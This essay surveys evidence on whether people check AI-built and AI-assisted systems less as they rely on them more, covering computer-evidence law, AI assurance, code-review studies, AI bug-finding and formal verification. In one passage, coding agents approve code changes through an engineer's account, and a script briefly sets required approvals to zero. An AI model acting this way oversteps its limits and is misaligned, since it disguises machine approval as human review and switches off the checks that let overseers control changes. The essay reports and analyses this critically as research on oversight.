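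Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records how members of the House of Lords tried to move faster. On 10 March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. Courts would have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House that other countries were stricter. He said that German systems must pass formal test protocols before a court relies on their output, and that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. Arbuthnot had gathered that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts work. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

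The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee writes those rules. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) lists rules to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting evidence from computers, but does not mention the presumption.

In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed a rule for machine output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. If such output were offered without an expert witness, it would have to meet the same standard of reliability as an expert's opinion. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The proposal fits the evidence required to the type of machine better than the English presumption does, because a court's reasons for trusting a thermometer are very different from its reasons for trusting a trained model.

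Several responses to the English consultation dealt with AI. In its submission, PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, called both section 69 and the presumption outdated. It observed that police and courts now use systems whose outputs are probabilities, such as biometric tools that identify suspects and generative AI that drafts witness statements and crime reports. The legal reform charity JUSTICE argued to Parliament in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that AI and deepfakes make the reform more important.

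With such systems, it is no longer clear what "operating correctly" means. Suppose police compare a face from a security camera with a million photographs, using a model that wrongly matches one photograph in 1,000. The model will produce about 1,000 false matches while working exactly as its maker specified. A court that presumes the computer was operating correctly still has no reason to believe the match is right. To judge the match, the court needs the error rate, the size of the collection and the other evidence against the suspect.

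Police will soon rely more on AI. In July 2026, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, the government accepted a recommendation to legislate for AI in the review of evidence, and planned trials of tools that summarise digital material, aiming to use them in every police force in 2027. The Home Office promises rigorous testing. An average fraud case contains over 4 million documents, so officers can't read everything, and an omission from an AI summary could be as hard for a defendant to discover as a bug in Horizon. This is one clear case of growing dependence on AI's output. To establish the general trend in the third premise, researchers would have to compare what people rely on AI for with the evidence behind each use, and the published arguments about the presumption don't include that comparison.

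### Where AI assurance can go wrong

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence in a system. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) name three ways it could fail for AI. It might address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public and others who depend on them. Both have spent decades on the assurance of critical systems such as aircraft controls.

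Aviation engineers describe the environment in which a system will work, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that these cover every hazard. They then verify that the finished system meets the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure in this last step, even though it consists mainly of code review, static analysis and testing. The accidents came from flaws in the requirements and the assumptions behind them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not addressed the hazard of a single faulty sensor. The failure of Ariane 5's guidance software had the same kind of cause.

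Trained models make both hazard analysis and verification harder. Engineers have to verify them from the outside, by trying random inputs or by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby say that these methods give very low confidence. A general-purpose model also has no fixed environment, so its maker cannot list the hazards, and each company that builds a product with it must do that work. These companies may presume that the maker has made the model safe, while the maker presumes that they have analysed their own hazards.

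Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what a test measured from the more useful claim that people draw from it. Suppose red-teamers try 1,000 times to get a model to reveal a customer's bank details and never succeed. By the 3/T rule, with attempts in place of hours, the model would reveal them in at most 0.3% of attempts of that kind. The more useful claim is that thieves will not succeed either, but thieves choose their own methods and may try millions of times. To support that claim, engineers need a theory of why the red-teamers' attempts represent the thieves', and Bloomfield and Rushby find that AI evaluation lacks such theories.

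Bloomfield and Rushby do not think more of the same testing would be enough for the most dangerous uses. An aircraft's controls must be many orders of magnitude more reliable than an ordinary app, and engineers reach that level with different methods, including independent guards around parts they cannot fully trust. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their approach is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Its demands would also be excessive for a model that suggests film titles. But they warn that small risks can become intolerable when a popular model repeats them on a vast scale.

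### When a good record is enough

It is often rational to presume that something works because it has worked before. Checking takes time, and the Ministry of Justice warns that trials could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device works. Thimbleby, who criticises the presumption, agrees in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that it speeds up litigation. An imperfect machine may also be better than the alternative. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that surgeons make enough mistakes for a moderately dependable robot to lower the risk of many operations.

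This defence succeeds for most of what people rely on. If a bad exchange rate costs a tourist a few pounds and the bank can correct it the next day, a year of good service is enough evidence. Such reliance is justified trust by the definition above. The defence fails when people mistake the record for evidence about a use it does not cover.

One reason is that conditions change or vary. Suppose the warehouse floor is wet for one hour in every 1,000. The robots' 1.68 million failure-free hours then include only 1,680 on a wet floor, so the upper bound on the failure rate there is 1.8 per thousand hours, 1,000 times higher than the overall bound. If the company then sends the robots to a cold store with ice on the floor, it has no record of how they perform there.

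A supplier's unannounced update can undermine a service record as well as a safety case. A bank that has used the same outside fraud-detection service for a year may count 8,760 hours of good performance, but if the supplier replaced the model last Monday, most of those hours were recorded with a model that is no longer in use.

Records are also misleading when people miss failures. If staff notice only one failure in ten, the bound rises from 3/T to 30/T. Failures are especially easy to miss when AI writes summaries or answers questions, because a wrong answer often looks as good as a right one. People also tend to watch a machine less closely once it has worked for a while, so detection may get worse as the record gets longer.

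A record is least helpful against failures that are rare and severe. Littlewood and Strigini mention that telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes out of service a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. A clean record puts a bound on how often a system is likely to fail, but not on how much damage one failure could do. Suppose the bank's settlement system has run for three years without a failure, so the bound is one failure a year. The bank can accept this if a failure costs £10,000. But if a single failure could bankrupt the bank, three more clean years would only halve the bound, and the bank would have risked bankruptcy throughout. It would do better to cap the amount the system can settle before a person has to approve more.

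## Whether people check AI-built systems less

The fourth premise of the argument is that people check less relative to the amount that needs checking. Testing this means separating how much checking people do in total, how much each change gets, and how likely a check is to find an existing fault, because one can rise while another falls.

Suppose reviewers at the bank check all of its 100 changes a month. Ten contain a serious fault, and the reviewers find six of them, so four get through. With coding agents, the bank makes 200 changes a month, and 20 contain a serious fault. The reviewers now check 140 changes, including 14 of the faulty ones, but they are in a hurry and catch only seven. The other seven get through, along with the six in changes nobody checked, for a total of 13. The reviewers are doing 40% more reviews than before, but more than three times as many faults get through.

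Most studies of AI and code review count reviews, comments and approvals. Few measure how likely a reviewer is to find a fault, because that would require knowing which faults reviewers missed.

### The review queue

Delays build up well before a team runs out of reviewers. Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of 10 changes a day, and that changes arrive at random and vary a lot in how long they take to review. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is:

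average delay in days = 1 ÷ (changes the reviewer can handle per day − changes arriving per day)

When 8 changes arrive a day, the average delay is 1 ÷ (10 − 8), or half a day. At 9.5 it is two days, and at 9.9 it is ten. The reviewer still spends a tenth of a day on each change, and the rest of the delay is waiting. Going from 8 arrivals to 9.5 adds only 19% to the work but quadruples the delay, because a reviewer with almost no spare time can hardly catch up after a busy morning or a difficult change.

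When more than 10 changes arrive a day, the review queue keeps growing. At 12 a day, it grows by two changes a day, so about 40 are waiting after 20 working days. The team must then add reviewers, slow down or check less. New reviewers need time to learn the system. Some open-source projects instead restrict which contributions they accept. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars, and that 74% of those policies required human involvement in AI-assisted contributions.

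Checking less is the easiest choice, and it shortens delays. If the reviewer spends half as long on each change, they can review 20 a day, twice as many as before. With 12 changes arriving a day, the average delay is then an eighth of a day, shorter than it was with 8 arrivals and careful reviews. A manager who tracked only delays would conclude that the team had solved its review problem, even though each change was being reviewed less carefully.

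### Why people check less well when a machine is usually right

People may also become worse at checking, even when they have time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they expect the machine to do it better than a person, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people cannot stay attentive for long when almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they no longer practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

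Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured the effect in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers flew a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The volunteers were supposed to catch the malfunctions the system missed. They caught about 33% of them when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

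In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the gauges. They were very good at catching the malfunctions the system missed, whether or not its reliability varied. This kind of complacency depends on having other work to do, and programmers who review an agent's changes usually have plenty of it. The driver in the 2016 Tesla crash was supervising a system that worked nearly all the time, which is closer to the job Bainbridge described. Code review differs from both watching gauges and supervising a car, because reviewers choose when to read each change and don't have to catch a brief signal.

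Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar effect in code review. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub during about seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The agent-written changes had not become smaller. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards everyone.

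Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this best, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers would have fewer faults to comment on. Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved, and all four main agents received updates during 2025. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) later reported a similar result, but it uses the same dataset, so it is not independent support. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by planting known faults in agents' changes and checking whether reviewers miss more of them as they gain experience.

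### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review at one company as its output rose sharply. Some of the researchers also worked on the Cursor study. The company sells a customer-support platform and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company gave its engineers commercial coding tools without spending limits. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of when each developer used AI.

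The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests per developer.

He and colleagues again used difference-in-differences to estimate how much of the rise AI caused, this time comparing developers who started using AI with colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. Their main estimate is a 46% gain at April 2026 levels of use, which is less than the full doubling because it excludes anything that raised everyone's output in the same month. Two stricter versions of the method gave smaller average effects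 that could be due to chance.

Reviewers could not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company had more developers and each produced more, so there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The table shows how review changed. Its last two columns show how many pull requests each share would represent if there had been 100 before the mandate and 310 after it.

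| Type of review | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Number before | Number by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People at this company therefore reviewed far more changes than before and commented on more of them. But each change got less checking on average, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, but approving twice as many this way leaves less time for each.

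The waiting times fit the queue model. At the peak in 2025, one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from the first saved change to the merge, and this figure later fell. For pull requests that a human reviewed with comments, the same figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall delay fell because fewer changes were reviewed this carefully, and towards the end the company was letting AI review and approve some changes automatically.

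The records also help to show whether human review fell because reviewers were overloaded or because they were complacent. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The fall in human review therefore seems to result more from the volume of changes than from reviewers trusting AI.

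He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and after an AI-written change, the author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers acknowledge that these tests are weak. They had no data on incidents, and a growing volume of new changes lowers the share of reversals even if quality hasn't improved. Still, if human reviewers had been catching many serious faults, such a large drop in human review should have let more through, unless automated checks caught them or the damage has yet to appear.

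This was a single company with generous budgets and a public target, so its experience may be unusual. Merges without review also rose in the records that Faros AI analysed.

### What review records leave out

In open-source projects, human review of agents' work seems much rarer. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61% and reviews only by AI agents for another 23%, so a person visibly took part in reviewing only 16%.

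Duma and colleagues warn that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving any trace. They also counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had approved it. At the company with the doubling mandate, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, so the same method would have missed the most common form of human review there.

In projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, 69.9% of the agents' pull requests and 69.2% of the people's had either no recorded review or only a machine's. The 84% figure is therefore poor evidence that people check AI's work less than they check each other's. The reviews did differ in content, however. About 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on human-written changes. A reviewer who gives such an instruction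 may not have judged the code.

Other records suggest that people have become stricter about reviewing agents' changes before merging them. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over 50% of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for human-written changes, which had held steady at about 14%.

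The 14% for human-written changes is far below the 69% that Duma and colleagues found. The two groups studied different sets of changes and counted reviews differently, and these choices made a bigger difference than whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Agarwal and colleagues found that one such choice could reverse a result. In 40.1% of the agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

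A recorded approval doesn't necessarily mean that a person checked the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London fintech startup where Manji leads an engineering team of three. The startup required someone other than the author to approve each change, partly to show an auditor that a second person had examined it. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into its main code, not counting automatic updates to outside packages, and every one had a valid approval. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account. Agents had also worked on at least 57 of those 71 changes.

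Manji stresses that human decisions were not missing from all 71 approvals. Some recorded a decision Manji had made, and others were left to the agent, but Manji kept no record of which were which. GitHub's records looked the same in both cases, so a researcher counting approvals would have classed all 71 as human review.

The account that let agents approve changes also let them suspend the approval rule. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Manji describes this as a deliberate exception, but any agent with the same access could have done it. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people change such rules.

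The startup's other two engineers said that reading the changed lines alone added little. They found more when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. One ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the automated checks had passed. That engineer also had review agents read the code and draft the reviews, then checked the agents' findings. Someone working this way can reject a false alarm but may not notice a fault that the agents missed. Answers from two engineers are only illustrations, but they suggest that the number of lines a person reads is a poor measure of how thoroughly they check a change.

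### Reports and signs of closer checking

New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding* (2026) surveyed 200 US technology managers, and 62% said their teams often or always trusted AI-generated code enough to release it without checking every line by hand. New Relic gives no matching figure for human-written code, so the survey can't show whether teams check AI-generated code less. The managers were also describing other people's work, and New Relic sells monitoring software, which its report presents as the remedy.

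Of the same managers, 94% said that in review they rated AI-written code higher in quality than human-written code, but 78% reported more incidents in service. New Relic infers that the code looks better than it is. This may be true, and would make faults harder for reviewers to find. But incidents can also rise because a company releases more changes, and the survey did not measure the failure rate per change.

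Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These answers show what reviewers think they should do, which may differ from what they do when they have many changes to review.

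In an experiment summarised by Rahman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to decide whether to accept revisions to code. They varied the complexity of the code and whether a label named a person or an AI as the author. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If AI makes code more complex, as several of the earlier studies found, reviewers may miss more faults even when they are as careful as before.

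Some evidence suggests that people check AI-written code more closely in practice. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. But only 6,519 of the conversations began with a person reviewing an agent's code, and some of the extra rounds may have been instructions to the agent, like those that Duma and colleagues found.

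In some datasets, reviewers have also rejected agents' changes more often than people's. In January 2025, the reviewers that Yu and colleagues studied approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of human-written ones, though by June they approved agents' changes more often. A rejection doesn't always mean the reviewer checked carefully. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Peralta and colleagues found a clear agent failure in only 35.7% of the rejected agent pull requests they examined.

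Human review was not very thorough before AI either. Duma and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing brief discussions, few reviewers and rapid approvals. At the company with the doubling mandate, 11% of pull requests had no human review before the mandate, and people approved another half without comment. Because review was already limited, its decline since then may have let through fewer extra faults than one would expect from the percentages.

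Code review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues. When one programmer writes a change and another reviews it, at least two people know something about it, but if agents do both, perhaps nobody does. Even if the agents catch every fault a person would have caught, the engineers who have to repair the system during an incident will start out knowing less about it.

### The competence shadow

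Engineers who use AI to look for hazards face a similar problem at an earlier stage. Bloomfield and Rushby trace accidents of modern aircraft to flawed requirements and assumptions, so mistakes in a hazard analysis can matter more than mistakes in code. Siddique argues in *The Competence Shadow* (2026) that engineers who start from an AI's draft become less likely to think of the hazards it leaves out. For a robot that cares for elderly people at home, the draft might cover mechanical failures and collisions but omit what a person with dementia might do around the robot.

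Siddique's model has four mechanisms, each of which leaves the engineer with only a fraction of their usual ability to find such omissions. Siddique picked the fractions as plausible examples:

- scope framing: the AI's list shapes what the engineer thinks of as a hazard, so other kinds are harder to imagine (0.8)
- attention allocation: the engineer spends most of the time checking the AI's entries and little looking for missing ones (0.3)
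- confidence asymmetry: the engineer doubts a hazard that the AI did not list and may drop it (0.7)
- time compression: managers see the AI finish a draft in minutes and shorten the schedule, for example from 40 hours to 24 (0.6)

The model multiplies these fractions. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. The engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed drops from 85% to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 9%. Together they find 65% plus 9% of the remaining 35%, or 68%, which is less than the 85% the engineer would have found alone.

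When a hazard analysis takes less time, managers may schedule even less time for the next one, an effect Siddique calls a ratchet. A list of hazards does not show what is missing from it, so the faster analysis still looks complete to them.

In the model, the order of work greatly affects how many hazards are found. If the engineer finishes an analysis first and the AI then looks for gaps, together they find about 90% of the hazards. But this calculation assumes that the engineer keeps the full time for the first analysis, and a manager hoping for savings might cut that time.

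Starting from the AI's draft can also be worthwhile if the AI is good enough. Siddique puts the threshold at 74% of hazards for the example above, but that seems to be an error, because the paper's formula gives about 84%.

Siddique has not tested the model on safety engineers and calls for experiments to measure the four fractions. The closest evidence in the paper is a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities, but the experiment did not test hazard analysis. The model's result depends on how much of their ability engineers keep when they start from an AI draft. If the AI finds 65% of the hazards, engineers would have to keep about two-thirds of their ability to do as well as they would alone, whereas Siddique's example values assume they keep a tenth.

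## Using AI to test, review and prove systems correct

At the company that doubled its output, AI review became more common while the share of changes reviewed by people fell. Whether the changes got less scrutiny overall depends on how good the AI reviews were. AI can also search existing software for flaws and write proofs that programs are correct, so it might add more scrutiny than it removes.

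### AI as a reviewer

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests from a collection of coding agents' work on GitHub. Teams merged 68% of the pull requests where only people had commented and nobody had formally approved or rejected the change, compared with 45% of those where only automated review tools had commented.

To find out why, the researchers examined the 98 pull requests that had only machine comments and that teams had closed without merging. They counted a comment as useful if it raised a problem such as a crash, a security hole or poor performance, and they identified these comments mainly by keywords. In 60% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were useful by this measure.

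Merge rate is a poor measure of how many faults a reviewer finds, because catching a fatal flaw would lower it and never objecting would keep it high. A pull request with no human comments may also be one that no maintainer wanted, whatever the tools wrote about it. Chowdhury and Ferdous blame useless comments for the abandoned changes, but they did not score the comments on merged changes, which may have been no better. The most common tool among the 98 was GitHub's security scanner, so the result is only partly about reviews by language models.

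A better test is to give an AI reviewer code with known faults. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test that used 21 logic bugs from widely used programs, including the database SQLite. Anthropic's researchers gave a model the unrepaired code and counted a bug as found only if the model produced an input for which the old and repaired versions gave different results.

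Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs when it reviewed the code without hints, and 20 when the researchers also gave it the rule that the code was supposed to obey. An agent reviewing the bank's payment service might likewise catch more faults if engineers wrote down the rule that each payment must leave the account only once.

Without hints, newer models found many more bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, because the later models could recall most of the bugs that developers had disclosed by the end of 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, the three models found zero, one and five, respectively. The test didn't compare the models with human reviewers. A model could also submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, so the scores don't show how many false alarms a team would have to sort through.

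In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace people as the routine reviewers of code. Earlier research at Microsoft found that human reviews seldom catch deep errors in logic. Monperrus expects people to do even worse with agents' code, which looks plausible and passes its tests, and expects their reviews to become a formality as more code awaits review. An agent can read the whole file, its history and its tests, then repair a fault and run the tests again. Under this proposal, a separate agent would review each change, and people would decide only on high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

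Monperrus presents no new experiment. The essay's main evidence that agents are capable is that they resolve over 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from Python projects. Each of those tasks starts with a problem somebody has already noticed, whereas a reviewer has to notice the problem first. Monperrus concedes that an agent may silently approve a change that would have made a person hesitate, and that a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code. To address this, Monperrus proposes having several different agents review a change and requiring them to agree.

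Teams can already adopt much of this plan. The tools that Chowdhury and Ferdous studied could only comment, but Manji notes that GitHub's Copilot reviewer can now give approvals that count towards the number a project requires.

### Finding flaws in software already in use

AI's clearest success has been in finding security flaws in established software. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. With a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws for a single release, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. In a month, Anthropic and about 50 organisations with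 early access to that model found over 10,000 flaws rated high or critical.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by 22 May 2026 and confirmed 91%. The firms probably did not receive a random sample, so false alarms may be much more common among the other 21,119.

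The model was worse at judging how much a flaw mattered. It rated eight of the published flaws as critical, and only one kept that rating after review by maintainers and independent scorers. Temporal Server's maintainers changed one rating from critical to low because an attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential. A flaw's danger often depends on how people install and protect the program, which the source code does not show.

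Scrutiny, as defined at the start, requires someone to stop or correct a fault as well as find it. Techzine reports that by late May, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Until someone patches a reported flaw, it remains in the system and more people know about it.

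AI may shrink the backlog of faults that has built up over decades. The Swedish report *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*, from etn.se, describes what happened when Anthropic's model examined curl, a program for transferring data. The model reported five flaws as confirmed, but curl's developers accepted only one, which they gave the lowest severity. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, called the excitement about the model mainly marketing, but the developers had already removed two or three hundred bugs with the help of other AI tools, so there may have been few left to find. Curl is also unusually well maintained, and the backlog would not shrink in a project that adds faults as fast as it removes them.

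### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that about 70% of websites use. In October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider take control of a server. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains the underlying mistake. When PHP ran out of memory, it jumped to its clean-up routine, sometimes in the middle of building a piece of data. The routine treated the half-built data as complete, which let an attacker run commands by sending the right request.

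A developer noticed signs of the PHP vulnerability in 2024, according to the Japanese site @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). At the time nobody had a working attack, every proposed repair had drawbacks, and the project failed to choose one. On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif, 12 days into an audit, reported an attack that worked. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and another security company, Wiz, reported a different attack route on 24 August. All three used AI, though ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes a consultant who says a person at Calif decided where to look.

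The repair was much less orderly. News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and the PHP developers brought the release forward to the next day. A company with early access to the repairs published them about six hours too soon, which gave attackers a chance to compare the old code with the new. Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organisations that could not update to take their systems offline. The Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took sites down, and Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations were running versions no longer in active support. The October release also left an unlikely route of attack open, and PHP's *News Archive* (2026) later advised users to keep one feature switched off until the next release.

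About three weeks after the update, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Some experts thought people had exaggerated the danger, because the attack was harder to carry out on a live site than in a demonstration.

The audits removed a dangerous fault that people had failed to remove in two years. Without them, attackers might well have found it, since several teams with AI tools did so within two weeks. Those teams were not entirely separate, because Calif was using OpenAI's models, as Sundararajan explains in *Black October*. But the PHP Foundation had only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, and since July the project had also had to handle over 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI had greatly increased the amount of searching without a comparable increase in the number of people who could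 judge the reports and prepare fixes.

### What a proof establishes

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Unlike a test, it can cover every possible input. This small function moves money between two accounts:

```python
def transfer(payer, payee, amount):
    if amount > payer:
        return payer, payee
    return payer - amount, payee + amount
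```

A function that transfers money between two accounts takes their balances and an amount, all in pence, and returns the new balances. A specification might require that, for all whole-number inputs of zero or more, neither new balance is negative and the total of the two balances is unchanged.

A tester could try a million combinations of balances and amounts and still miss some, but a proof covers them all with two cases. If the amount is larger than the payer's balance, the function returns both balances unchanged, so neither becomes negative and the total stays the same. Otherwise, the new balances are payer − amount and payee + amount, which are both at least zero. The amount cancels when they are added, so the total again stays the same. A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq accepts a proof of this kind only if every step follows from fixed rules.

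However, the specification has a serious gap, because a function that always returned the old balances would also satisfy it without ever transferring any money. An engineer can fix this by requiring the payee to receive the exact amount whenever the payer can afford it.

The proof also depends on its assumptions. It covers only amounts of zero or more, so if another part of the program sends an amount of −50, this function takes 50 pence from the payee. It treats numbers as unlimited in size, so it would not hold in a language where large numbers overflow, as one did on Ariane 5. The double payments in the earlier example could still happen, because each call would be correct on its own. The proof also does not cover a faulty memory chip or a customer who types the wrong account number. Similarly, a proof about a car's braking software can show that the software sends the right command,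 but not that the tyres will grip an icy road.

Published proofs have the same limits. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a verified compression program with the theorem that compressing and then decompressing any file under one gigabyte returns the original. The theorem is useful and easy to read, but it does not by itself cover compressed files that are damaged or made by an attacker.

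The proof may also describe something slightly different from the program that people run. Anthropic and its collaborators built FlashProve, a system that can prove which AI model produced a given reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system exists as a paper, a formal description in Lean and working code. The team doesn't promise that the three match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

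### How much AI can prove

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software because experts had to write the proofs. AI has quickly reduced that work. The DafnyBench benchmark measures how often a model can restore the hints that a proof checker needs to verify a program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a best result of about 68% in the original study and about 89% in a later test of newer models. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.7% with a system that uses the checker's error messages to repair failed attempts.

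Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built a prover on an ordinary commercial model, Claude Fable 5. It settled all 189 tasks in the VERINA benchmark by proving or disproving each statement. The researchers then made a harder test in which AI also wrote the programs and specifications. A coding agent solved programming exercises in Rust, a tool translated the solutions into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about them. The prover proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements (52.7%), with up to 30 minutes for each.

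These statements were harder to prove partly because the programs had realistic limits, such as numbers that can overflow. But the programs were small, and the researchers left out those that keep information from one call to the next, as a payment service must. Such a success rate also measures only how often AI can prove a statement, not whether the statement is what users need.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal Protocol, which encrypts messages in several popular apps. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks, whereas expert teams have historically needed years for such a task. Human experts reviewed every specification, and the proofs covered both the design and the compiled code that runs on devices. To test the system, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the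 code, and the system proved each altered version insecure.

Libnanews' *Signal* (2026) reports that the proofs are about 6.5 million lines long but depend on some 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. The proofs also assume that the basic cryptographic components work, and they do not cover the whole app. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that earlier verification by Signal's own developers sped up the work. The project shows that AI can verify important code that is already in use, but it was a research demonstration and not yet a routine step before each release.

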